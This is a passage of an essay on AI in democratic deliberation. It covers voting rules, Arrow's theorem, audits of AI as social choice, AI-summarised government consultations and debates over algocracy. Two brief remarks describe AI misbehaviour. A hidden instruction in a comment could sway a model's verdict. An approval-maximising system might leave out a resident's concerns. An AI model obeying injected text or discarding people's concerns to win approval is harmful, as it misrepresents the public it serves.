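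His main objection is that the machine has to end in agreement, so a discussion that left people clearer about why they disagreed would count as a failure. He thinks the designers have misread Jürgen Habermas, the philosopher they named it after. For Habermas, people must be open to agreement to argue honestly, but they need not reach it, and he calls consensus "unattainable". Volpe (2025), in *Toward an Artificial Deliberation?*, accepts that AI can benefit deliberation but has related doubts about what kind of agreement such a system generates, how morally inclusive it is and what kind of rationality it implies.

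But designers can change the goal of agreement. Revel and Pénigaud point out that the same machine could highlight areas of disagreement if it were instructed to. AI mediation therefore need not always push people towards consensus, but the complaint about control remains because the participants had no say over the instructions.

A wider objection concerns who owns these tools and which organisations they bypass. Palomo Hernández argues that research of this kind also serves as marketing for Google, since a public that sees less risk in AI will demand less regulation. That objection is about incentives and would apply even to a tool with no faults. He also objects, more directly to the design, that the machine leaves out the parties, unions and associations that usually carry demands from small meetings to the wider public. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026)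 describes a related critique, that treating participation as a technical problem takes the politics out of it. The eight residents by the river could form an association and campaign for the barrier for years, which would put much more pressure on the council than eight comments in an online form.

### One set of ballots, three winners

The critics' case is easiest to check with an explicit voting rule. The ballots from the earlier Schulze method example are enough for this: 40 residents rank the projects road, library, barrier; 35 rank them barrier, library, road; and 25 rank them library, barrier, road.

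| Rule | How it counts | Result | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | First choices only | Road 40, barrier 35, library 25 | Road |
| Runoff | The top two face each other | Barrier 60, road 40 | Barrier |
| Pairwise majority | Every option faces every other | Library beats road 60–40 and barrier 65–35 | Library |
| Borda count | 2 points for first place, 1 for second, 0 for last | Library 125, barrier 95, road 80 | Library |

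Each project wins under at least one rule, even though the residents' preferences stay the same and the votes are counted correctly. The road wins under plurality, although 60 residents rank it last and it would lose a head-to-head vote against either of the other projects.

The list of options can matter just as much. If the council drops the library before the vote, perhaps because of its running costs, the barrier beats the road 60 to 40 under all four rules. The residents who would have voted for the library may never learn that it would have beaten both other options.

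The order of voting can also decide the result. Revel and Pénigaud cite the political scientist William Riker's point that majority preferences can be incompatible. Suppose 34 residents rank the projects road, library, barrier; 33 rank them library, barrier, road; and 33 rank them barrier, road, library. The road beats the library by 67 to 33, the library beats the barrier by 67 to 33, and the barrier beats the road by 66 to 34. If the council holds a vote between two projects and then a vote between the winner and the third, the project left out of the first vote always wins. An official who knows the preferences can therefore choose the result by choosing the order, as long as residents vote sincerely.

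Anyone can recount paper ballots under a different rule, but it is much harder to do the equivalent when a language model reads 300 comments and writes a conclusion. Revel and Pénigaud propose "AI Reflectors", in which a model would prompt people to think through their opinions and then summarise them, possibly without any ratings or voting rule. They suggest that such tools would have no gatekeepers except the models, but concede that the results would be harder to interpret. The claim about gatekeepers is too generous, because the model would still have to combine the opinions somehow, and residents could not see how much weight it gave to each. Revel and Pénigaud also suggest a useful test, in which a model is given deliberately lopsided sets of opinions to measure whether its summaries exaggerate the majority's view.

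### What Arrow's theorem implies

Critics can also appeal to a theorem that the economist Kenneth Arrow published in 1951. It concerns rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more options into one collective ranking. The collective ranking must be consistent, so if it places A above B and B above C, it must place A above C. Arrow added three conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the collective ranking does too.
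- The collective order of two options depends only on how people rank those two, and not on their views of a third.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Arrow proved that no rule can satisfy all of these requirements. In the town's vote, for example, plurality fails the condition about third options. The road beats the barrier 40 to 35 when the library is on the ballot but loses 60 to 40 when the library is removed, although nobody has changed their mind about either project.

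*Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* quotes the economist Amartya Sen, who called the requirements in Arrow's theorem "very mild conditions of reasonableness". Designers must give up at least one of them. More capable AI cannot remove that choice, because a neural network that converts individual rankings into a collective one is still a rule of the kind Arrow studied.

Arrow's theorem guarantees that each rule will break a condition for some possible ballots, but not necessarily for the ballots people cast, so it does not imply that every collective decision is arbitrary. In the town, nobody ranks the library last, so the projects fit on a line with the road at one end, the library in the middle and the barrier at the other end. When everyone's ranking fits such a line, majority preferences cannot form a cycle. Here they give a consistent order of library, barrier, road. The rules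 in the table produce three different winners because they use different parts of the information in the ballots, not because the majority's preferences are incoherent. A vendor that chose plurality therefore could not blame the result on Arrow's theorem.

The theorem also applies only to rankings. If residents scored each project from 0 to 10, the town could choose the highest average and satisfy comparable versions of Arrow's conditions, but the designer would have to assume that one resident's 8 means the same as another's. The designer could also drop the requirement for a complete ranking. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* describes proposals for objectives that leave some options unranked against each other. In the town, such a system could rule out the road and let the residents choose between the library and the barrier.

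### How far votes limit designers

Defenders of participation reply that the votes limit what designers can choose. If 70 of the 100 residents ranked the library first, it would win under all four rules in the table. It would have a majority of first choices and would beat each rival by at least 70 to 30. Under the Borda count, it would receive at least 140 points, and no other project could receive more than 130. A designer who wanted the road would have to falsify the count or remove the library from the ballot, and residents would probably notice either.

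This reply is correct for large majorities and short lists of options, but smaller majorities give less protection. In an example from Revel and Pénigaud, four of seven voters rank option *a* first, yet *a* loses the Borda count 9 points to 8. With three options, one is certain to win only if more than two-thirds of voters rank it first. With *m* options, the share must exceed (*m* − 1)/*m*, which is 75% for four options and 90% for ten.

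A designer can therefore weaken even a 70% majority by adding an option. Suppose the council adds a community hall. The 70 library supporters rank the hall second, and the other 30 residents rank it first and the library last. With 3 points for first place, 2 for second and 1 for third, the hall beats the library by 230 points to 210. Under the other three rules, the library would win by 70 to 30.

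Designers can also adopt a rule that limits their own choices. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) proposes that the Habermas Machine choose only from the "proportional veto core", which guarantees minorities some influence. A group with a given share of the votes can rule out roughly the same share of the options. With the town's three projects, any group of more than a third of voters can rule out one. The 60 residents who rank the road last can therefore exclude it, and the 40 who rank the barrier last can exclude the barrier, which leaves the library. The guarantee is less clear when the options are written statements, because the possible statements are endless. If the machine chooses only among the drafts it has produced, a minority can veto only those drafts.

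Another proposal, in *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (2026), lets the public decide which options are acceptable before someone else chooses among them. Each option needs enough approval on its own, so a popular one cannot help an unacceptable one pass. This would stop a council from building something that most residents reject, but the council could still leave the library off the list unless residents could also nominate projects.

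### A test of public influence

Votes may tightly limit one system and hardly affect another, so outsiders need a way to measure the difference. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, propose to analyse an AI system as if it were a voting rule:

f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) = Y

The system is f, and X is the task it receives. P₁ to Pₙ are the stated preferences of the *n* people it affects, and Y is the output. In the town, X might be the 300 comments and a request for a digest, each P might be a resident's wishes about what the digest should cover, and Y would be the digest. An auditor only needs to run f with different inputs, not to understand how it works.

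Bachmann and colleagues then adapt the standard requirements, or axioms, of social choice theory. One axiom, anonymity, requires the system to ignore who holds which preference. They doubt the value of anonymity here, because a system can treat everybody equally by ignoring everybody, and because the people a decision affects most may deserve more influence.

Participation is more useful. It requires that taking part never leaves a person worse off:

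f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ) ≿ᵢ f(X, P₁, …, Pᵢ₋₁, Pᵢ₊₁, …, Pₙ)

The left side is the output when person *i* takes part, the right side is the output when *i* stays away, and ≿ᵢ means "is at least as good for person *i* as". Some familiar voting rules fail this requirement. In the town's runoff, the barrier wins, which is the worst result for the road's 40 supporters. If 16 of them had stayed at home, the road would have come last with 24 first choices, and the library would have reached the runoff and beaten the barrier by 49 to 35. Those 16 people would have got their second choice by not voting. An AI system can fail the requirement in another way, by using what people reveal to pursue its own objective. For example, a system built to maximise approval might infer from a resident's comments that she will accept almost anything, and then leave out her concerns.

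Unanimity requires that the system never choose an output if everyone prefers another that it could have produced. Pareto efficiency extends this to cases where at least one person prefers the alternative and nobody prefers the chosen output. Neither ensures fairness, because an output that one resident loves and the other 99 hate can satisfy both conditions. Bachmann and colleagues also suggest a majority version, in which the system must avoid any output that most people like less than a possible alternative. On the town's original ballots, only the library meets this standard. If majority preferences form a cycle in which every project loses to another, no output can meet it and the auditor needs a different standard.

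Fairness may also depend on a series of decisions. Under one proportional standard, a group's share of influence over decisions should be at least as large as its share of the people. The eight residents by the river should then influence about two of every 25 budgets, and an audit of a single year could not show whether they had.

AI outputs vary from one run to the next, so Bachmann and colleagues propose counting violations instead of expecting perfect compliance. For participation, an auditor could remove each of the 100 residents in turn and count how many would have been better off staying out. For the other axioms, their more practical test compares the output with public input, f(X, P₁, …, Pₙ), to the output without it, f(X). If residents prefer the output without their input, the consultation has made the result worse. If repeated runs show no difference between the two, the consultation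 has probably had no effect.

These tests could refute the collapse argument for a particular system by showing that the output reliably follows the public's preferences. Bachmann and colleagues leave the benchmarks and concrete applications to future work. They also expect that an auditor will often have to use another AI model to estimate which output each person prefers, which would introduce that model's errors. In a small town, the auditor could ask the residents instead.

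A good score would still not show that the public controls the system. The company that runs the system is outside the model, because it decides what f is. The tests take the range of possible outputs as given, so if the council had removed the library from that range, a system that chose the barrier would pass them all. The company could also replace the system the next day. Residents would therefore have influence only for as long as the company allowed it, which falls short of non-domination.

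### Who designs the process that controls the designers?

One remedy is to let the public choose the objective and the rule. Bachmann and colleagues say the public should also decide how much weight each group gets, perhaps through a council of citizens advised by experts.

Zaghouani makes a more specific proposal, for a system that would score each draft statement as follows:

α × endorsement + β × coverage + γ × diversity − δ × erasure

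Coverage measures how well the draft reflects the main groups of opinion, diversity how well it reflects minority views, and erasure how far it omits important criticisms. The weights given to these measures can decide which draft wins. Suppose two drafts score the same on coverage and diversity, but the first scores 0.8 for endorsement and 0.6 for erasure, while the second scores 0.6 and 0.1. If the weight for endorsement (α) is 0.8 and the weight for erasure (δ) is 0.2, the first draft wins by 0.06. If both weights are 0.5, the second wins by 0.15. Facilitators and participants' representatives would therefore agree on limits for the weights in advance and sign them as a "deliberation constitution".

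Critics reply that this only moves the problem to an earlier step. Somebody has to choose the representatives, write the first draft of the constitution and decide how many signatures it needs. Zaghouani leaves open whether choosing the weights can itself meet the standards of good deliberation. If the public also votes on that process, someone must design the vote, and so on.

Suppose the town's residents vote on whether to use plurality, a runoff or pairwise majority, and everyone knows that these rules lead to the road, the barrier and the library, respectively. If residents care only about the result, they will rank the rules exactly as they rank the projects. A plurality vote then selects plurality, a runoff selects the runoff and a pairwise vote selects pairwise majority. Another round of voting therefore leaves the first designer's choice in place.

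The example depends on residents knowing which project each rule will favour. If they were choosing a rule for the next 20 budgets, they could not know whom it would benefit each time, so they would have more reason to choose one that seemed fair to everyone. This weakens the regress but does not end it, because someone still has to organise the first vote.

The more general reply is that every constitution has the same problem. The people who drafted a country's first constitution could not get their authority from the rules they were about to write. If an unchosen starting point ruled out self-government, no democracy would count as self-governing, and the objection would not be specific to AI. On this reply, a starting rule can become the public's own if the people who live under it can change it. Revel and Pénigaud similarly describe deliberative democracy as a process that corrects itself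 over time, with no correct "collective will" outside its procedures. Among the critics, Palomo Hernández comes close to the same standard when he insists that nothing, including the procedures, should be immune from challenge.

The power to amend is a good answer to the regress only when people can use it. If the town starts with plurality, the road wins, and the 60 residents who rank it last have a reason to change the rule. They can if a simple majority is enough, but if a change needs two-thirds of the vote, they fall seven votes short, and the 40 supporters of the road can keep a rule that nobody voted for. Residents also need to know what the present rule is and what another would have produced. This is much harder to work out when a language model combines their views without an explicit rule.

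Amendment also requires whoever runs the system to carry out the change. The council can bind itself and the vendor to do so, but it has almost no influence over the developer, so the critics' argument is hardest to answer in the developer's case.

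## The view that AI should inform decisions but never make them

Residents who cannot control the company behind a model can still limit what the model does. The town could use AI to translate leaflets, explain the budget and sort comments, but leave the choice between the road, the library and the flood barrier to a vote. A biased model might still mislead people, but the result would depend on their votes. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* argues that AI should "inform and enable choices, not make them". The philosophers Lazar and Manuali (2024) defend this principle more fully in *Using LLMs to Enhance Democracy*.

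### Six democratic values

Lazar and Manuali reviewed projects that used language models to summarise opinions, aggregate them, represent voters or facilitate discussion, and judged each use by six values common in democratic theory. Most of the projects dated from the year or so after GPT-4's release in early 2023.

| Value | What a democratic procedure should do |
|---|---|
| Equality | Give everyone the same standing, even though officeholders have more influence |
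| Authorisation | Keep public power under citizens' control, so that those who use it have permission and must answer for it |
| Participation | Let people exercise civic virtue by taking part |
| Conciliation | Help opponents find compromises, and give losers a clear reason to accept defeat |
| Transformation | Let people change their views by engaging with those who disagree |
| Collective intelligence | Draw on what many people know in order to decide well |

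Equality, authorisation and participation make democracy valuable in itself, while conciliation, transformation and collective intelligence are benefits it brings. All six matter more when the state is about to use coercive power than when a company is choosing how a chatbot should behave, as in several of the projects.

Summarising serves these values if the summaries are accurate. It lets a government consider far more of what people write, so more people can have a say. Models' record on long documents was mixed, but Lazar and Manuali expect researchers to overcome this. They also see little harm in AI facilitators, but they see little benefit because deliberation is short of participants willing to give up their time, and they suspect that people compromise more readily face to face.

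They are much more critical of AI delegates. Besides keeping citizens from practising politics and hearing their opponents, delegates might weaken collective intelligence, which depends on people making different mistakes. Condorcet's jury theorem shows why. Suppose 101 voters face a question with a right answer, and each has a 60% chance of getting it right. If their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If 101 delegates run on one model and all make the same errors, the majority is right only 60% of the time. Real delegates would fall in between, and so would real voters, because they often read the same newspapers.

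Lazar and Manuali also doubt that politics needs AI to write new compromise proposals. Everyone in the town already knows about the road, the library and the barrier, but the road's supporters don't want to give it up, and a cleverly worded statement may win their approval only by being vague. They point out that most of the experiments had participants calmly discuss, like a jury, questions that hardly affected them.

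### A count that anyone can repeat

People who hold this view object to letting a model decide mainly because the losing side would have little reason to accept the result. In the town's runoff, the barrier beat the road by 60 votes to 40. A supporter of the road can recount the ballots and see that 11 voters would have had to switch sides to change the result. Suppose instead that a language model is given the 300 comments and outputs the verdict that the town wants the barrier. A different random seed (the number that sets the model's random choices) or an instruction hidden in one of the comments might have changed the verdict, and the road's supporters cannot inspect how the model reached it.

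A procedure for settling conflicts should therefore be fair, simple, secure, transparent and contestable. Lazar and Manuali think a majority vote with constitutional protection for minorities meets this standard and that language models do not, and arguably never will. Grossi (2026), in *Computational Challenges in Scaling Democratic Deliberation*, bases a similar argument on replication. If people cannot in practice repeat a computation, nobody can justify its result to them. Grossi thinks a large model's trillions of parameters rule out repetition, even for someone who has the random seeds. A platform should therefore prefer a simpler algorithm that does the job approximately, except perhaps for frequent, low-stakes decisions.

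Technical work has made the claim about repetition partly out of date. *DiFR* (2025) describes how to replay a provider's answers on a trusted copy of an open model, which has public parameters. From 300 tokens (words or parts of words), the test could detect almost perfectly whether the provider had substituted a heavily compressed version. *EigenAI* (2026) removes the small variations between runs, so the same model, prompt, seed and type of hardware give exactly the same output. For closed models, *FlashProve-Next* (2026) aims to produce a proof that anyone could check on an ordinary computer without seeing the parameters.

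If a town ran an open model and published the comments, instructions and seed, outsiders could repeat its verdict. This would show that nobody had tampered with the result, but not why the road lost or which step its supporters should challenge. In a vote, the count explains the result. The objection that people cannot understand the procedure is therefore stronger than the objection that they cannot repeat it.

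Some systems also combine a model with a published rule. In the Habermas Machine, a model writes the drafts, but participants rank the leading ones themselves, so anyone with those rankings could recompute the winner. They could not easily check the shortlist, which rests on predicted rankings. If the town voted on AI-written projects, the model could not choose the winner, but it could leave the barrier off the ballot unless residents could add their own projects. Lazar and Manuali could accept such an arrangement, since they allow AI to support a fair procedure that meets their standard.

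### Consent and equal control

Revel and Pénigaud ask why a sufficiently sophisticated AI system should not replace voting, given how crude votes are. Their first answer is that there is no definite popular will for it to discover. The same ballots can produce different winners under different rules, and people's preferences depend on how they are asked. A secret ballot protects voters from pressure, while an open vote makes them answer for their choice. The two can give different results, and neither reveals the "real" will of the people. Elections, polls and AI summaries are all representations of that will. They can be reasonable or unreasonable, but never final. If one system were taken to embody what the people want, a government could silence its opponents in the name of a will they supposedly share.

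The case against letting AI make binding decisions cannot rest only on the premise that the people's will has no form independent of a procedure. If that premise is true, a vote does not reveal the people's will any more than a model does. Revel and Pénigaud therefore need further reasons to prefer the vote, and they cite consent and control.

Consent has to be informed, so everyone must be able to understand the rules that transfer power, and must know that everyone else can too. A model that weighs sentences by complex pattern recognition fails this test, unlike "one person, one vote." People can knowingly agree to a lottery, so a rule can be unpredictable and still pass. But the test is demanding, since few voters could carry out the Schulze method by hand. It seems more reasonable to require only that voters understand the basic idea of the rule and that rival parties can check the count.

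Control must also be shared equally, a requirement Revel and Pénigaud take from Pettit, the theorist of non-domination. Residents could not verify that a model had given every comment the same weight. If AI systems cannot answer for their decisions, residents also could not challenge the model afterwards as they can challenge an official. A very capable system might make matters worse, because few people would feel qualified to overrule a system they believed to be far wiser than themselves, while voters can withdraw authority from a politician whose judgement they doubt.

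Revel and Pénigaud apply the same restriction to their own proposal. They want the summaries from AI Reflectors to be "bending rather than binding", putting pressure on politicians without having legal force.

### Habermas's two tracks

The distinction between pressure and binding force comes from Jürgen Habermas. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas*, he outlined it in an early book on the public sphere and developed it in *Between Facts and Norms*, published in German in 1992. In his theory, democratic politics has two tracks.

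The informal track includes conversations in cafés, unions, campaigns, newspapers and online forums. Flynn explains in *Communicative Power in Habermas's Theory of Democracy* that these publics cannot make binding decisions but are also under no pressure to decide. They can notice problems that officials have missed and discuss them at length, so Habermas called this track a "context of discovery". The formal track is a "context of justification" because its parliaments, courts and government agencies make binding decisions and must justify them in public. Law connects the two tracks by turning the "communicative power" that citizens generate when they reason together into the state's power to act.

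In the town, people with flooded cellars might complain to their neighbours, start a petition and persuade a local newspaper to investigate. The council would then have to vote on the barrier and give its reasons. The decision is legitimate only if arguments made among neighbours can reach the council and the council has to answer them.

Lazar and Manuali want language models on the informal track, where they could moderate online discussion, reorder social media feeds to discourage extremism, answer conspiracy theories with tailored counterarguments, and translate or simplify official information. They would also welcome projects like Recursive Public, which used Pol.is and language models to help people in Taiwan set priorities for AI policy, as long as such forums did not claim to settle disagreements. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* agrees that models should be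 kept at a distance from formal decisions. It adds that AI should make information easier to access without shortening the time people spend thinking about it.

However, Flynn finds that Habermas was unclear about whether communicative power lies in the arguments of informal publics or mainly in the institutions that can make binding decisions. If it lies in those arguments, a company whose model ranks the news and rewrites petitions affects the source of legitimate power, even though it makes no binding decisions. Keeping AI out of formal decision-making would then protect less than Lazar and Manuali hope.

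Public consultations are also hard to assign to either of the two tracks, because citizens give their views but a government asks the questions and uses the answers. Lazar and Manuali admit that there is no clear boundary between the tracks, and they expect better models to help governments learn from consultations.

### When advice decides

Governments have begun to rely on AI summaries in consultations. The UK government's Consult tool sorts responses into themes. MLex's *UK govt AI tool accelerated decision to abolish water regulator* (2025) summarises an official statement about the tool's use on more than 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry. The sorting cost £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. That is less than 1.6 seconds per response, so the experts cannot have read most of the responses. The government said the tool sped up its decision to abolish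 Ofwat, the water regulator. Ministers might well have reached the same decision without it, but much of what they learned from the responses must have come through the tool's themes.

Computer Weekly reported that the government planned to use Consult on major consultations without having officials read every response. Officials would still review the themes and the sorting on an interactive dashboard. This should help them spot a response sorted under the wrong theme, but they are less likely to notice that a theme is missing.

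Officials may also defer to a summary because it is already in front of them. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool evaluation* (December 2025) used two tests that could help detect this. The first was a blind trial that compared the tool with human analysts. The second was a live pilot in which reviewers could see and amend the tool's analysis, and evaluators then compared the original with the amended version. Agreement in the pilot is hard to interpret, since reviewers may leave a theme unchanged because they agree with it or because that is easier. If agreement were much higher there than in a comparable blind trial, deference would be a likely explanation. According to Think Digital Partners' *DfT turns to AI to tackle consultation data overload* (2026), the department stresses that its policy experts make the final decisions, but this does not show how often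 they depart from the tool's analysis.

Some officials already regard the tools as neutral. A planning officer in MHCLG Digital's *Stress testing an AI tool to explore its potential* (2026) hoped that AI would "ensure an objective point of view". Another official said in AI News' *AI tool speeds up government feedback, experts urge caution* that Consult "takes away the bias". Two remarks are weak evidence of how officials behave, but people who think a summary is objective have less reason to check what it is based on.

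Leaders can also use a summary to justify what they already wanted to do, a danger that Revel and Pénigaud acknowledge. A Canadian case shows how hard this is to prove. The government used four language models to analyse 64,600 responses to a consultation on AI policy, and also used AI to analyse 32 papers from its expert group. *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) argues that the official report hid the experts' disagreements. Some experts wanted to regulate quickly and others warned that broad rules would hurt Canadian firms, but the report presented trust as a settled goal. Geist, a law professor, could make this criticism because the government had published the experts' papers. It had not published the survey responses. The evidence is limited because Geist also relied on AI summaries and specifically asked for areas of disagreement. It also cannot separate the models' influence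 from that of the officials who wrote the report.

Human officials can also smooth over disagreement unseen. In the Consult test, two groups of experts agreed with each other only 55% of the time. The tool agreed with at least one group 83% of the time, although matching either of two groups is easier than matching one in particular. Lazar and Manuali accept that human summarisers are biased but expect their biases to cancel out. Suppose ten officials each read 30 of the town's comments, and one of them thinks people exaggerate about flooding. The other nine will probably read most of the riverside comments, whereas a model that plays down flooding does so in all 300.

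This reply works only if officials have different biases, and people who work for the same minister may not. A model's bias is also easier to test for, since an auditor can run the same comments again with new instructions. Lazar and Manuali make a stronger point when they add that officials can answer for their errors. In one initiative listed in the OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026), AI helped with the summary but people still read and checked every response. This safeguard suits Lazar and Manuali's view, but it gives up some of the savings that make the tools attractive.

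### What would change their minds

Better technology could address several of the objections. If models reliably preserved rare but serious concerns, such as those of the eight residents by the river, Lazar and Manuali would welcome them in consultations. They would also have to reconsider their doubts about AI mediation if it produced lasting compromises between people with a lot to lose. Delegates that challenged one another and made original proposals would weaken the objection about collective intelligence.

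Evidence that officials defer to AI summaries should lead people who hold this view to want stricter limits on AI advice. Researchers could test for this by removing an important theme from half of a set of summaries and counting how many officials noticed. If few did, limiting AI to advice would not be enough to keep humans in control of decisions, and officials would need to read the original responses themselves, or at least a large random sample of them.

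Greater accuracy would not address the rest of the argument. A delegate that predicted its user's vote perfectly would still take part in that person's place, and a model that chose better projects would not give residents an equal share of control. According to Revel and Pénigaud, a developer also could not show that a model had found the town's true collective will, because no such will exists.

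Results still matter to Lazar and Manuali, since collective intelligence is one of their six values. They also note that, for the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson, democracy is valuable in itself only if it also brings benefits. If the town's votes left eight homes to flood every few years and a model's decisions would have protected them, people who hold this view would have to say how much flooding they would accept to keep equal control. Lazar and Manuali do not say how to weigh one value against another.

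## The view that good results could justify rule by AI

Some people think governments earn their authority by governing well. They would struggle to explain why the town should keep voting if its votes let the riverside homes flood year after year and an AI system would have protected them.

In *The Perfect Politician*, the philosopher Theodore Lechterman imagines an "algocrat", an AI that would read everything anyone has digitised, allow for the biases in that material, and govern by its own judgement of justice and the common good. It would know from citizens' votes or data what they wanted, but would decide which of those wants deserved weight. An algocrat could therefore reject a foolish policy that citizens wanted, whereas an AI delegate should vote for such a policy if its user wants it.

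Many defences of democracy are instrumental, valuing it for what it produces. In Lechterman's account, democracies tend to respect human rights, settle conflicts peacefully, achieve prosperity, limit inequality and give people much of what they want. He argues that if an AI ruler did all this more reliably, and engineers had solved the problems of bias, hacking and manipulation, consistent instrumentalists would have to accept handing over power as "a moral obligation". He doesn't recommend this, but thinks it shows that democracy needs a better defence.

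In *The right to a competent electorate* (2011), the philosopher Jason Brennan makes a related argument, that citizens have a right to competent government and that universal suffrage violates it by giving power to voters who know too little. On this view the riverside residents have suffered an injustice as well as bad luck, because their neighbours' ignorance led to the flooding. Brennan's remedy is a moderate form of "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best, which would restrict the vote to competent citizens. David Estlund's *Why Not Epistocracy?* (2003) derives the word from the Greek for knowledge. Brennan was writing about human voters, but an AI system more competent than any of them would seem to satisfy the right even better.

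Non-instrumental defences of democracy may also be vulnerable. One holds that equal votes express people's equal standing, since giving some people more power implies that they are wiser or worthier than others. Lechterman replies that an algocrat would not be a member of society, would not expect privileges, and would have every citizen equally subject to it. This reply assumes that nobody controls the algocrat. If a company's engineers could retrain it, they would have far more power than their fellow citizens, which is the kind of inequality the defence objects to.

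### Danaher's opacity argument

The philosopher John Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, uses "algocracy" to mean a system in which algorithms collect and organise the information behind public decisions, and so limit how people can take part in them. This is less dramatic than Lechterman's ruler, because nothing has to seize power. A government that relied on software to sort consultation responses would be partly algocratic.

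Danaher adapts an argument that Estlund set out in order to reject it. Some political outcomes are better than others, whatever procedure leads to them, and a procedure's legitimacy depends on reaching them. Some people are better than others at recognising these outcomes. Procedures are therefore more likely to be legitimate if those people hold most of the power. Replace "people" with "algorithms" and the same reasoning supports algocracy. Danaher's objection has three steps:

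1. Legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and to understand them.
2. Growing reliance on algorithms reduces both participation and understanding.
3. Reliance on algorithms therefore threatens legitimacy.

Danaher's example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm assigns each item to whatever shelf has room, so unrelated products sit side by side. Workers know the purpose is to save space, but they cannot find anything unless the algorithm plots their route. Danaher expects public decision-making to become similarly dependent, one sensible step at a time, as officials adopt systems that work well and lose the ability to work without them.

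Danaher thinks people need more than a rough idea of what a system does, such as a tax agency's explanation that its algorithm picks out likely evaders. In his view, an authority that coerces people must treat them as moral equals, and so must let them examine and dispute the factors it relies on, though they don't need to follow every line of code. He sees three obstacles even to this moderate standard: secrecy laws protect many systems, machine-learning systems generate their own rules, and programmers build each system on top of others until nobody understands the whole.

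Secrecy alone can cause the problem. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a case that Rost discusses, the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, provided they received warnings about its limits. The tool was a simple statistical model that anyone could have understood if its developer had not kept it secret. Other systems are harder to explain even with full access. According to Rost, researchers can now identify individual features inside commercial AI models but cannot yet use them to explain whole decisions. The second step of Danaher's argument is therefore still plausible, although further research could overturn it.

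Danaher thinks legitimacy depends on both procedures and results, so he would weigh a loss of understanding against the benefits of algorithms rather than have governments abandon them. An algorithm can, for example, find tax evaders whom an understaffed agency would miss. The legal scholar Tal Zarsky adds that automated decisions may protect minorities from officials' unconscious prejudice, though Danaher warns that programmers can write the same prejudice into the code.

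### Volkov's reply

Danaher's first step takes a standard that philosophers developed for human rulers and applies it to algorithms. Volkov (2025), in *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, questions whether that standard applies to algorithms in the same way. On Volkov's account, opacity makes a government illegitimate only because it leads rulers to violate the public's rights or their own obligations. Algorithms do not seem to be bound by these obligations in the relevant sense, so the usual standards apply to them with less force.

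A mayor who refuses to say why she rejected the flood barrier wrongs the residents, because she owes them reasons. A forecasting model, like a river gauge, has no obligations to anyone. If the model breaks no obligation by giving no reasons, Danaher needs another explanation of what is wrong with letting it decide. Volkov concludes only that opponents of algocracy must find new grounds for calling it illegitimate, not that it is legitimate.

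This reply is weak because somebody has to put the algorithm in charge. The council owes residents reasons, and it still owes them when it delegates the decision to an algorithm, which has no duties of its own. Otherwise, officials could avoid explaining any decision by delegating it to software. Volkov's argument is therefore stronger against objections to an algocrat that nobody appointed or operates than against objections to any system a town could buy. It does show that critics who call an algorithm opaque should also say who owed an explanation to whom.

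### "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?"

In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2007) accepts that some people know better than others what a government should do, but he denies that this gives them the right to rule. He calls the inference from knowledge to authority the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know exactly which operation a patient needs, but the right to perform it comes mainly from the patient's consent.

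The inference from good results to a right to rule needs a further premise, such as that whoever knows best may make and enforce laws. In *The Expert/Boss Fallacy* (Cato Unbound, 2006), part of an online debate with the economist Bryan Caplan, Estlund tests that premise on religion. It implies that if Catholic teaching were true, Catholics would be entitled to rule everyone else, which few people would accept. He concludes that expertise justifies power only if the claim to expertise is acceptable to all reasonable points of view, including mistaken ones. Objections from people who are "crazy or vicious" do not count, so a racist cannot veto equal rights.

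He still cares about results. If fairness were all that mattered, he points out, a town could toss a coin instead of voting, since a coin gives no one more influence than anyone else. He compares democracy to a jury trial, whose verdict binds people even when it is wrong, partly because trials tend to get the answer right. Democracy likewise has to do better than chance, and better than any other procedure that reasonable people could accept, but it doesn't have to be the most accurate method. An algocrat could therefore make better decisions than the voters and still have no right to replace them.

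In *The Circularity of General Acceptability?* (2006), Caplan objects that "because I know best" is a better answer to Estlund's question than "because there are more of us". He adds that the test of acceptability comes close to assuming democracy in order to defend it. In *On Bosses* (2006), Estlund concedes that majorities boss people too. Caplan's charge of circularity has some force, because someone who thinks experts should rule need not be crazy or vicious, and if that person's objection counts, democracy may fail the test as well. Brennan admits that epistocracy seems to fail the test, but considers universal suffrage the greater injustice.

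Estlund worries that educated rulers may share a bias that nobody has noticed yet. Researchers can correct for race, class, gender and religion, but a reasonable citizen can still suspect that some other factor biases these rulers. An AI system has no social class, but a citizen can similarly suspect that its training data or developer has biased it.

Estlund's case is weaker against limited forms of expert rule. Lippert-Rasmussen's *Estlund on Epistocracy* argues that it does not rule out all of them, and Danaher takes up Lippert-Rasmussen's point that a group may know best about only a few decisions, for a limited time. Residents who distrust one another's politics might all accept a flood model that had been right for 20 years and let it decide when to close the barrier's gates. Such a record also matters on the view in Viehoff's *Authority and Expertise* that an expert's orders are worth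 following only if people can identify and follow them more easily than they can judge the matter themselves. In a divided society, different citizens would have reason to trust different experts.

In *Political Authority and Expertise*, Peter adds that political questions are often so complex that no sufficiently robust expertise exists. Better AI should weaken this objection for factual questions, such as how far the water will rise. It is less clear what would count as expertise on how much a library is worth to people who have never had one.

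Public support does not settle whether rule by AI is generally acceptable. Lechterman cites a 2021 IE University survey in which 51% of Europeans supported replacing at least some politicians with AI, as did more than 75% of Chinese respondents, 40% of Americans and 31% of Britons. The survey predates ChatGPT, so few respondents can have had a particular system in mind. Even a much larger majority would not answer Estlund's question, which is whether the remaining objections are reasonable.

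### Collective moral achievement

In *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, Donahue (2025) argues that the most popular objections to epistocracy do not apply when the ruler is an AI system. He objects instead that a people, as distinct from its individual members, needs the opportunity to build a record of meaningful moral achievement, and that no form of epistocracy gives it enough opportunity to do so. He calls this the Collective Moral Achievement Objection.

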